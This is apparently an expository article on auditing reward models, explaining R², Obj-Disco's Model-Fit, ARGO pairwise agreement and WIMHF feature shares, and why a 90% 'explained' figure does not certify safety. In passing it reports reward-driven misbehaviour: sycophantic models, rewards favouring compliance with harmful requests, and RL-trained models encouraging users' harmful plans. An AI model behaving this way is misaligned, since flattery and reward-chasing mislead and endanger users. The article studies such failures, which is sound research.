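# What a high share of explained reward variance does and does not certify about safety

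## Rewards, audits and the share of variance explained

Developers do much of the final stage of a language model's training by scoring its answers. A scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Often the scoring rule is itself a trained neural network, so no document lists which qualities it rewards. Auditors try to reconstruct that list in plain words, naming qualities such as detail and politeness and estimating the weight of each. They often report how well they succeeded as a single figure, the share of the reward's variance that the named qualities account for.

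### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is a trained model that gives a score to a response, and the score serves as the training signal for another model. It learns from comparisons. People see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces the final layer, which outputs word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, and trains the result to give the chosen response the higher number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual link between numbers and choices, the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ is

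$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An option has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no predicted choice, so a single response's score has no meaning on its own. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of one small reward model, points out that scores must be compared between responses to the same prompt, since training never compares any others. The scale is also arbitrary and varies widely between published reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word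 and had ten open reward models score every token (word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as the answer. The average score ranged from about −30 in one model to about +17 in another, and the variance from under 0.001 to about 12. A half-point gap is therefore enormous in some of these models and small in others.

The language model under training is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. Left alone, this process can end in repeated or nonsensical text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this stage, and maximise

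$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence from the reference policy is penalised, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the optimiser move the policy further from the reference to increase reward.

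Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores without changing the policy's weights. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and shows the user the one with the highest reward. A larger n means stronger selection for high reward. Lambert notes that the more expensive tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques.

### Why developers audit a reward

Comparison data record which response people picked but usually not why, so any feature that correlates with being picked can affect the reward score. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven preference datasets for differences between responses that predict the choice. In votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points at equal length, and users often voted for toxic content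 instead. By contrast, annotators of HH-RLHF, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic, tended to mark down responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests. A developer who trains on the LMArena votes therefore rewards compliance with harmful requests, whether or not anyone at the company intended to.

Flattery can enter the reward in the same way, even in good reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. The team took questions on which a model scored the right answer highest, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in about 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The results for length were mixed. When the team padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170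 words to about 480, an older reward model gave the padded versions higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, had acquired the opposite bias and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Some biases predate a reward model's training on comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining (2026)* traces differences in values between reward models to the pretrained language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues found very low scores for words naming minority groups, including "homosexuals", even as answers to a harmless question. They suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness, since such words appear disproportionately in responses that annotators reject.

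Commercial training runs have had the same problem. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o conspicuously sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Another case is better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and one reward stood out. OpenAI had designed it to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but had unknowingly also created an incentive to mention creatures, and the reward favoured the outputs that did so in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

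### Objectives, residuals and R²

An auditor explains a reward in terms of qualities of the responses, such as "gives more detail". *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) defines an objective as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, for simplicity between 0 and 1. The score must be close to what a person would give after reading the objective's description. "Gives more detail" is an objective by this definition. In practice, the scores usually come from an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score responses against a written description.

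The auditor then fits a simple function, such as a weighted sum, that turns the objective scores into a predicted reward. This prediction is the explained reward, $\hat r$. The residual is what remains, the actual reward minus the explained reward. The variance of the reward is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean $\bar r$. For N responses, the share of explained variance is

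$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\hat r_i)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

An explanation that predicts the mean for every response has an R² of 0, and one that predicts every reward exactly has an R² of 1. On responses not used for fitting, R² can fall below 0 if the explanation predicts worse than the mean. Dividing by the variance removes the arbitrary scale of the score, so auditors can quote R² for reward models with different scales, such as the ten above. It also makes R² specific to the audit distribution, the set of prompts and responses on which it is measured.

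### Six responses worked by hand

In an invented case, a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold and asks which to take. Antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. The auditor collects six responses and scores each on two objectives, "gives more detail" and "has a warm tone". Five responses correct the user's mistake, but Response E goes along with it.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Actual reward | Explained reward | Residual | Squared residual |
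|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 6.0 | −0.6 | 0.36 |

The explained reward comes from least squares, the weighted sum with the smallest total of squared residuals. The scores here are balanced, so the weights are simple differences of averages. The most detailed responses (C and F) average 4.8 and the least detailed (A and D) 1.8, which gives detail a weight of 3. The warm responses average 4.5 and the cool ones 2.5, which gives warmth a weight of 2. The overall mean is 3.5, and a starting value of 1 makes the prediction match it:

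explained reward = 1 + 3 × detail + 2 × warmth

The squared residuals add up to 1.60. The squared distances of the six actual rewards from 3.5 add up to 16.60. Dividing both sums by six does not change their ratio, so R² = 1 − 1.60/16.60 = 0.904, or 90%.

An R² of 90% is a good fit by the usual standards of regression, but it leaves errors almost a third as large as the spread in the reward. Here the root-mean-square residual is about 0.52, and the reward's standard deviation is 1.66. These errors are large enough that the explained reward picks the wrong winner. Best-of-n with these six responses returns E, which has the highest actual reward, but a reader who knew only the weights for detail and warmth would expect F. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the explained reward gives F an 82% chance of beating E, while the actual reward gives E a slight edge.

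### Three claims behind one figure

Suppose an audit of a real reward model finds that a list of objectives explains 90% of the variance in the reward. To decide what this implies about the safety of training a policy on that reward, a reader has to distinguish three claims: that the explanation predicts the reward, that it identifies what drives the reward, and that training on the reward is safe.

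R² directly measures only how well the objective scores predict the reward. If the auditor computed it on responses not used in the fit, a value of 0.90 means that someone who knows only the objective scores can predict the reward, for responses of that kind, with the average accuracy just described. The six-response example doesn't support even this claim, because it fitted three numbers to only six data points. A real audit can use thousands of responses, which makes the claim easy to check.

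A regression alone cannot establish that the objectives in an explanation cause the reward. Suppose the responses in the table with detail scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 had 100, 200 and 300 words. An auditor who used word count in place of detail would get the same explained rewards, the same residuals and the same 90%. One auditor would conclude that the reward favors informative answers and the other that it favors long ones, and R² would give no basis for choosing between them. An objective's weight can also include the effect of something missing from the list. Suppose response E earned a bonus of 1.5 points for agreeing with the user's mistake. Without the bonus, its reward would have been 4.0, and the same calculation would have given warmth a weight of 1.5 instead of 2. Only one point of the bonus appears in E's residual. The other half point is counted in the explained reward, which makes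 warmth look more valuable than it is.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them, and that a model can learn a feature from the data either way. Better evidence of causation comes from changing one thing in a response and scoring it again, as Fein and colleagues did when they padded correct solutions. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar experiment inside the network. Telling the user "You're right, I'm wrong" after a correct answer raised the reward sharply. Switching off three internal features that respond to such phrases reversed only part of the increase, so the features did affect the reward but did not fully account for it.

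Showing that a reward is safe takes more than predicting it or identifying what causes it. Among other things, someone has to judge whether its objectives are acceptable. When Chen and colleagues audited a public reward model meant to promote helpfulness, a representative run found three active objectives: specific and clear practical advice with a weight of 0.35, length and verbosity with 0.27, and permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts with 0.08. An audit that found these objectives and explained 100% of the reward would be excellent, but no careful developer should use that reward as it stands. Conversely, a reward that is hard to explain may be harmless if the unexplained part is noise or a preference for tidy formatting.

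The other missing premise concerns what training does with the reward. An audit scores existing responses, while optimisation produces new ones, which may fall where the residual is large. What the policy learns can also spread to prompts where the reward did not apply. OpenAI gave its "Nerdy" reward only when the prompt called for that personality, but as mentions of goblins increased in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. A perfect description of the reward would have shown that it favoured goblins, but not that they would spread to those other responses.

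## Different figures that are all called "explained"

Recent audits of rewards mostly headline a figure other than R², such as the share of a reward that a list of objectives "captures", or the share of what a stronger model can predict that a set of features recovers. These shares come from formulas with different denominators, so the same explanation can reach 90% on one and 50% on another. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing how the auditors built their explanation and what they tested it on.

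### How Obj-Disco builds an explanation

Chen and colleagues call their method Obj-Disco. It needs a series of checkpoints, copies of the policy that the developer saved during training. Every checkpoint answers the same prompts, which gives a trajectory of responses for each prompt, and the reward model scores every response. The method then adds objectives one at a time, each time choosing the objective that most reduces the remaining error. Engineers use the same greedy strategy, called matching pursuit, to approximate a signal with a few simple components.

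One round runs as follows:

1. The program draws 100 prompts at random. It computes the squared residuals that the current objectives leave on each prompt's trajectory, and keeps the 25 prompts with the highest average.
2. A language model called the proposer, usually GPT-4o-mini, reads these trajectories three at a time, along with the objectives already found. For each batch it suggests two new objectives, in phrases of five to ten words.
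3. An LLM judge, also GPT-4o-mini, scores the responses on each candidate from 1 to 10, with a rubric and sample answers to guide it. A linear regression finds the weights that best turn the objective scores into the reward, using every checkpoint except the last. The candidate with the lowest error on the last checkpoint wins.
4. The winner joins the list if it passes two checks. Otherwise the program discards it and starts another round.

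The user chooses how many objectives to look for. Weights cannot be negative, so a quality that lowers the reward must be stated as its opposite, such as "reduce repetitive and looping text generation".

One check, for interpretability, allows an average gap of at most 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the judge's scores and human scores. However, it uses the average of two models' scores, from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, in place of human scores. GPT-4o-mini also produced the scores under test, so its scores are partly compared with themselves. If it repeats them exactly, an objective can pass even when the two models differ by 0.30 on average. Chen and colleagues separately compared the judge with people, using 400 ratings from 15 participants, and found a correlation of about 0.50. This moderate correlation limits how far a reader can take an objective's wording at face value, because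 the regression uses scores based on the judge's interpretation of that wording.

The other check requires an objective's average score to follow a simple curve across the checkpoints, such as a straight line or a rise that levels off. It allows a mean squared error of up to 0.12, which is a typical miss of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, so only very erratic objectives should fail.

The error that the search minimises is Obj-Error, the root-mean-square residual over the responses of all $T$ checkpoints:

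$$\text{Obj-Error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_t}\left[(r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y))^2\right]}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at checkpoint $t$. In practice Chen and colleagues compute it on the last checkpoint alone, which tests whether weights fitted to early behaviour still hold later in training. Obj-Error is the measure in this method most closely related to R². Dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward on the same responses, squaring the result and subtracting that from one gives R². Obj-Error itself is in the units of the reward, so it cannot be read as a share. An Obj-Error of 0.1 corresponds to an R² of 75% if the reward's standard deviation is 0.2, and to an R² of zero if the standard deviation is 0.1.

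An objective's weight is the number of points by which the predicted reward rises when the judge's score on that objective goes from 0 to 1. How much of the variance the objective accounts for also depends on how much the responses differ on it. The three weights from the run on the helpfulness reward model add up to 0.70, but this does not mean that the objectives explain 70% of the reward. For a reward model from the Skywork family, the method gave coherence a weight of 1.20, which would be impossible if weights were shares.

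Lower error does not guarantee a more accurate list of objectives. In one test, Chen and colleagues built a reward from three known objectives (thoroughness, ethics and clarity) and asked the search for five. The search first found close matches for the real three, then added empathetic engagement and personalised follow-up questions, which the reward did not contain as separate objectives.

### What "over 90% of reward behavior" measures

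The abstract of the Obj-Disco paper states that the method "consistently captures > 90% of reward behavior" in popular open-source reward models. The quantity behind this claim is Model-Fit, which involves no residuals and no variance. Chen and colleagues train one policy on the true reward and another on the explained reward, then score the responses of both with the true reward:

$$\text{Model-Fit}=\frac{\text{mean true reward of the policy trained on the explained reward}}{\text{mean true reward of the policy trained on the true reward}}$$

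"True" here means only that the score comes from the reward under audit, whether or not that reward is good. The team ran the comparison with rewards built from three known objectives and with several trained reward models, using two policy models and two training algorithms. Obj-Disco was the only method tested that consistently exceeded 90%.

A ratio of mean rewards depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose the reference policy earns 4.0 on average, the policy trained on the true reward earns 5.0, and the policy trained on the explanation earns 4.5. Model-Fit is 4.5/5.0 = 0.90. Yet training on the true reward gained a full point, and training on the explanation gained only half a point. Adding the same number to every score, or subtracting it, changes the ratio:

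| Change to every score | Reference policy | Trained on true reward | Trained on explanation | Model-Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Subtract 4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Add 45 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 0.99 |
| Subtract 6 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1.50 |

All four rows have the same preferences and the same three policies, and the added constant does not change which policy maximises the training objective. In the last row, Model-Fit exceeds 1 even though the policy trained on the explanation is the worse of the two trained policies. Chen and colleagues mention that values above 1 can occur and treat them as a sign of a strong explanation, but that reading is reasonable only if the mean rewards are positive.

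The share of the gain does not have this defect:

$$\text{share of the gain}=\frac{\text{mean after training on the explanation}-\text{mean before training}}{\text{mean after training on the true reward}-\text{mean before training}}$$

It equals one half in every row of the table. Converting a Model-Fit into a share of the gain requires the reference policy's ratio, which is its mean true reward divided by that of the policy trained on the true reward. With a Model-Fit of 0.90, the explanation reproduces 80% of the gain if the reference policy's ratio is 0.50, half of it if the ratio is 0.80, and none of it if the ratio is 0.90.

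The paper's own scales leave this question partly open. In the experiments with known objectives, the reward is an equally weighted sum of three judge scores, so it has a natural floor and cannot be negative, but its zero point is still a convention. If a policy's average score rises from 6 to 8 out of 10, it starts at 0.75 of its final reward when the scores are divided by ten, and at 0.71 when the 1-to-10 range is rescaled to 0-to-1. Some of the reward is probably also present before training. One of the three objectives for summaries of Reddit posts was family-friendly language, which most summaries would presumably satisfy without any training.

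The paper does not describe any rescaling of the open-source reward models' scores before the division. The zero point of these scores is arbitrary, so the models' Model-Fit values are hard to compare with each other or with those from the controlled experiments.

The paper plots Model-Fit against training checkpoints, starting at step 0, before any training on the explanation. Each curve's value at step 0 is the reference policy's ratio, and only the rise above that value can come from the explanation. The text gives the level the curves reach, over 90%, but not their starting values, so a reader who wants the share of the gain has to read those values off the plots.

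One ablation is hard to interpret for the same reason. Chen and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with gradient boosting and then with a small neural network, both of which can represent interactions between objectives, and Model-Fit stayed similar. Interactions may matter little for these rewards, but if Model-Fit is already near 0.9 for the reference policy, it can't differ much between explanations.

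In a study that gives some independent evidence, sixteen participants made 480 judgments. Each time, they saw a response from the policy trained on the true reward and picked the most similar of four others. They chose the policy trained on Obj-Disco's explanation in 35.6% of cases, the reference policy in 20.6%, and policies trained on the explanations of two simpler methods in 27.1% and 16.7%. Guessing would give 25% each. Training on Obj-Disco's objectives therefore reproduces some of the effect of training on the true reward, and more than training on the rival explanations does. But participants found another response closer in nearly two thirds of cases, which falls far short of reproducing 90% of the behaviour in any everyday sense.

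### What Model-Fit captures that R² cannot

Model-Fit has problems with scale, but it measures the effect of training, which R² cannot do. It requires a training run, in which the policy moves towards whatever the explanation rewards and generates responses that the audit sample may not contain.

If longer answers in the audit sample are also better, an explanation that gives length a large weight can have a high R². But a policy trained on this explanation would learn to write extremely long, rambling answers, and both its true reward and Model-Fit would fall. Model-Fit can also be high when R² is low. Random noise in the residual lowers R², but it largely averages out over a training run and does the policy little harm. Model-Fit is therefore the better test of whether an explanation can replace the reward as a training signal.

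An auditor concerned with safety usually wants to know what the policy trained on the true reward will do, and a high Model-Fit does not show this. Among the six responses about antibiotics, strongly optimising the true reward returns Response E, and strongly optimising the explained reward returns Response F, so Model-Fit is 5.4/5.5, or 98%. If the reference policy picks among the six at random and so earns 3.5, the explanation reproduces 95% of the gain over that baseline. But E goes along with the user's mistake about antibiotics, and F corrects it. Two policies can earn almost the same average reward while behaving differently, so someone has to read the responses to find the difference.

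### ARGO and agreement on pairs

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), a method from OpenAI. ARGO explains a reward model with a rubric, a written set of grading criteria, rather than a weighted sum. An LLM judge uses the rubric to estimate the probability that the first of two responses to a prompt is better. The reward model also gives a probability for the same pair. ARGO searches for the rubric that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over many pairs.

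The search uses reinforcement learning. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge, which does not change, applies each one to a set of training pairs. The program scores each rubric by how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. An update then makes high-scoring kinds of rubric more likely, and a review of the latest attempts goes into the next prompt.

The main figure is pairwise agreement, the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model and a judge using the rubric favour the same response. Sodhi and colleagues studied reward models for two groups. Population A resembles ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B is made up of experts who know OpenAI's policies better. For Population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76%, but those trained directly on the users' choices reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model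 smooths out noise in those choices.

Guessing gives 50%, so 76% covers about half the distance from chance to perfect agreement. A rough conversion to R² is possible. If the reward gaps between paired responses and the gaps predicted from an explanation follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, then agreement $p$ implies a correlation between them of

$$\rho=\sin\left(\pi\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

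At 76% agreement, the correlation is 0.73. Squaring it gives the share of variance in the gaps that is explained, 0.53. At 90% agreement, the square happens to be about 0.90 too, so the two figures are easy to confuse. The conversion fails when a few gaps are far larger than the rest.

The agreement rate counts a pair with a tiny gap in reward as much as one with a huge gap. The quantity that ARGO optimises also depends on the size of the gap, so a judge incurs a penalty for giving even odds where the reward model gives nine to one. The six responses about antibiotics form 15 pairs, and the explained reward orders 14 of them correctly, for an agreement rate of 93%. The one pair it gets wrong is E and F, whose order decides which response best-of-n returns.

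It is also unclear how much of the 76% comes from the rubric's text. A capable judge with no rubric would presumably agree with the reward model on well over half the pairs, since both tend to favour relevant and competent answers. During training for Population B, the rubrics lost most of their explicit weights and override rules, including safety rules, and left the judge to combine the criteria, and agreement rose. The rubrics became simpler to read, but more of the scoring now happens inside the judge, where the auditor cannot inspect it. Running the same judge with an empty rubric would show how much the written criteria add.

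The rubrics are more informative than the agreement rate. The one for Population A ranks concrete deliverables above accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also describes a preference for accepting the user's premise. In a separate test on web pages, a reward model trained on aesthetic comparisons favoured the better-looking of two pages even though its buttons were broken. An auditor could act on any of these findings, but a change of a point or two in agreement would not have revealed them.

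Sodhi and colleagues did not train policies on their rubrics, and they list as an open question whether editing a criterion would change a policy trained on the edited rubric in the intended way. Agreement on existing pairs also does not establish causation. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewriting responses during its search to test a proposed scoring mechanism, then using the reward model's scores for the rewrites to improve the explainer.

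### Shares of what a stronger model can predict

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF) explains people's recorded choices in preference datasets and uses a reward model only for comparison. Movva and colleagues convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with a few active features, typically about four out of 32.

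Next, a language model writes a short description of a feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is especially strong. Another model uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and the description is kept if the labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature changes the odds that people choose a response, holding length constant.

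To find out how much the features capture in total, the team used all of them together to predict people's choices and measured the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUC is the probability that the predictor scores a random pair in which people chose the first response higher than a random pair in which they chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

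The features reached an average AUC of 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766. Chance is 0.5, so the features achieved 65% of the reward model's gain over chance (0.172 against 0.266). The paper reports 67%, presumably because it averages the ratio over datasets. The features also achieved 84% of the gain from a predictor that uses the full embeddings, so compressing 1,536 numbers into a few features loses fairly little.

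The share explained depends heavily on the denominator. The same 0.172 is 67% of the reward model's gain but only 34% of the gain possible with perfect prediction. The lower figure would be unfair, since people's choices are noisy and no method could predict them all. But the reward model is not the upper limit either, and a better one would lower the 67% without any change to the features. Movva and colleagues tried a larger reward model and found almost no improvement, so the denominator looks fairly stable for models of this size.

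The average also combines very different results. The features achieve 93% of the reward model's gain on LMArena's votes, 77% on PRISM (a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics), and 30% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, the 32 features miss most of what a reward model can learn from the choices.

The 67% compares how well the features and the reward model predict human choices, so it does not show that they use the same information. A feature set could match a reward model's AUC while favouring different responses in many individual pairs. The prediction also uses the features' numerical values, not their descriptions. A description only has to correlate significantly with its feature, so someone with only the descriptions would predict the choices less well. In Obj-Disco, the judge scores responses from the descriptions themselves, so its explained reward is a stricter test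 of them.

Features can account for all the variance in a reward without people understanding what they all represent. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model whose output is exactly a weighted sum of sparse features, so its R² on those features is 100% by construction. But the model has tens of thousands of features, 16 times as many as there are numbers in the network's internal state, and the team obtained descriptions for only some of them. The reward can be calculated exactly from the features, but it is explained in plain words only as far as the descriptions are complete and accurate.

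### Audits that report an actual R²

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, report the share of variance explained in the ordinary sense. They trained 11 language models in three simulated environments, where an LLM judge set the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be. Half of the simulated users wanted encouragement for a harmful plan or agreement with their politics. For responses to these users, the team regressed the reward on a harmful exploitation score from a separate judge, then added nine text features, including caution phrases, refusals, questions to the user and length.

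| Environment | Responses | R², harm score alone | R², with text features | Standard deviation of reward | Root-mean-square residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Advice | 5,080 | 0.291 | 0.477 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Therapy Talk | 5,528 | 0.054 | 0.241 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Political QA | 5,028 | 0.652 | 0.698 | 2.73 | 1.50 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Political QA has by far the highest R² but also the largest errors in reward points, because the reward there varies about three times as much. A developer who wants to know how far off a predicted reward may be needs the residual in points as well as the share of variance explained.

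A reward can encourage harm even when a harm score explains little of its variance. In Therapy Talk, the harm score explains only 5% of the variance, yet training on this reward led some of the smaller models to encourage users in harmful behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues warn against concluding from the low R² that the reward has little to do with harm, because the models may have written few harmful responses in this environment, leaving the regression little variation to work with. The gain from the text features also calls for some caution, since the team chose them after looking at responses whose reward departed most from the harm score.

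All of these values are well below 90%, as is the result in *Poolwise* (2026), where five ratings of each response account for 31% to 42% of the within-prompt variance in reward. These audits used fixed features rather than searching for the best explanation, so higher values may well be possible. But these results give no reason to assume that a Model-Fit above 90% comes with a similarly high R².

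The table sets out what a value of 90% would mean for each figure.

| Figure | Formula | What 90% would mean | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 − mean squared residual ÷ variance of the reward | Typical errors are about 32% of the reward's standard deviation | What causes the reward, and how training changes the responses |
| Obj-Error | Square root of the mean squared residual | Nothing, since it is in reward points and lower is better | How much the reward varies |
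| Model-Fit | Mean true reward after training on the explanation ÷ mean true reward after training on the true reward | Half of the gain from training, if the reference policy starts at 80% | The starting point, the arbitrary zero of the scale, and which behaviour earned the reward |
| Share of the gain | Gain in true reward from training on the explanation ÷ gain from training on the true reward | Nine tenths of the improvement in reward | Which behaviour earned the reward |
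| Pairwise agreement | Pairs with the same winner ÷ all pairs | The same winner in nine pairs out of ten, against five by guessing | The size of the gaps, and what is at stake in the tenth pair |
| Share of AUC gain | (AUC of the features − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the reward model − 0.5) | An AUC of 0.74 where the reward model reaches 0.77 | Choices that neither predicts, and whether both use the same information |

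## How the choice of prompts and responses moves the figure

R² depends on which prompts and responses the auditor scores. Changing them can move R² from near zero to near one even if the reward, the objectives and the size of the errors stay the same.

### One relation, many values of R²

Suppose the reward depends on a single objective by a rule that holds for every response:

$$r = a + bX + \varepsilon$$

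Here $X$ is the score on the objective, $b$ is its weight, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the reward that the objective does not predict. Let $v$ be the variance of $X$ across the responses and $s$ the variance of $\varepsilon$, and suppose that $X$ and $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated. The explained reward is $a+bX$. The constant $a$ adds nothing to its variance, and multiplying $X$ by $b$ multiplies the variance by $b^2$, so the explained reward has variance $b^2v$. Variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so the actual reward has variance $b^2v+s$. The residual variance is $s$, which gives

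$$R^2 = 1-\frac{s}{b^2v+s} = \frac{b^2v}{b^2v+s}$$

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed*, uses this formula to argue that the word "explained" misleads. The weight $b$ and the error variance $s$ describe how the objective and the reward are related, while the spread $v$ describes only the sample. Yet changing $v$ alone can move R² almost anywhere between 0 and 1. In every row of the table, detail has a weight of 3, as in the antibiotics example, and the typical error is 0.2 points.

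| Standard deviation of the detail scores | Variance of the explained reward | Residual variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 36% |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 69% |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.04 | 98% |

The last row shows the widest possible spread for scores between 0 and 1, with half the responses at 0 and half at 1. If an auditor samples from one polished policy whose answers are all about equally detailed, the result will be near the top of the table. Mixing answers from a weak model and a strong one moves the result towards the bottom. Obj-Disco pools responses from before, during and after training, which widens the spread of any quality that training changed. A narrow sample may also be why the harm score explained so little of the reward in Therapy Talk.

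The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* shows how the range of inputs changes R², using 100 simulated points scattered around the line y = 2 + 1.2x. R² is 0.94 when x runs from 1 to 10 but 0.15 when x runs from 1 to 2 with the same random errors, although the mean squared error is 0.647 both times. In another simulation, a straight line fitted to points that follow a steep curve still gets an R² of 0.85. A high R² therefore doesn't establish that the fitted model has the right shape, and an auditor who fits a straight line to reward against response length could miss that reward levels off or falls for very long answers.

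### Deaths in Chicago

Shalizi's main example uses daily deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000, excluding accidents. He first fitted a smooth curve with the date as the only predictor. Its typical error was just above 12 deaths a day, and its R² was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on which of two common definitions he used. The date predicts deaths because they rise and fall with the seasons, but it does not explain them.

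He then replaced the date with sulphur dioxide, particulates, temperature and ozone. These could plausibly affect mortality, but R² fell to 0.27. Putting the date back in raised it to 0.30. (The fitting method penalises wiggly curves, so a model with more predictors can have a lower R² than one with fewer.) In the usual wording, the date "explains" an extra 3% of the variance. The calculation treats the date and the pollutants the same way, and only outside knowledge about what can kill people distinguishes them.

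The model also misses the most important event in the data, a July 1995 heat wave that killed hundreds of people in the city. Although temperature is one of the predictors, the fitted values are far below the spike in deaths. Shalizi takes this as a sign that something very important is missing. The R² of 0.27 doesn't reveal this failure, because modest errors spread evenly over 14 years could produce the same value.

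In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets with the same means, variances, correlation and regression line. R Documentation's *Anscombe's Quartet of ‘Identical’ Simple Linear Regressions* reproduces them, and the software maker JMP gives the shared line as Y = 3 + 0.5X and the shared R² as about 0.66. In one set, ten of the eleven points have the same x-value, so the remaining point alone determines the slope. The equivalent in a reward audit would be ten answers of equal length and one much longer answer that determines the weight for length.

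King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, started with three points and added a fourth, far from them but exactly on the fitted line. The slope stayed at 0.25, and the errors on the first three points did not change. But the standardised coefficient nearly doubled, so R², which is its square when there is only one predictor, rose from 0.25 to 0.96.

In 1985, Kvålseth compared eight formulas that people use for R². Six of them give the same value for a least-squares line with an intercept on the data used to fit it, but for a line through the origin, one formula can give 0.98 and another 1.08. The formulas can also give different values on new responses. Suppose the reward has a variance of 1 and an explanation predicts every reward exactly two points too high. The squared correlation is then 1, while one minus the ratio of the mean squared residual to the variance is −3. An audit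 that quotes R² on new data therefore needs to state which formula it used.

### Variance between prompts and within them

A response can earn a high reward because all responses to that prompt score well, or because it beats the other responses to the same prompt. The variance of the reward splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\left(\bar r_x\right)}_{\text{between prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid x)\right]}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

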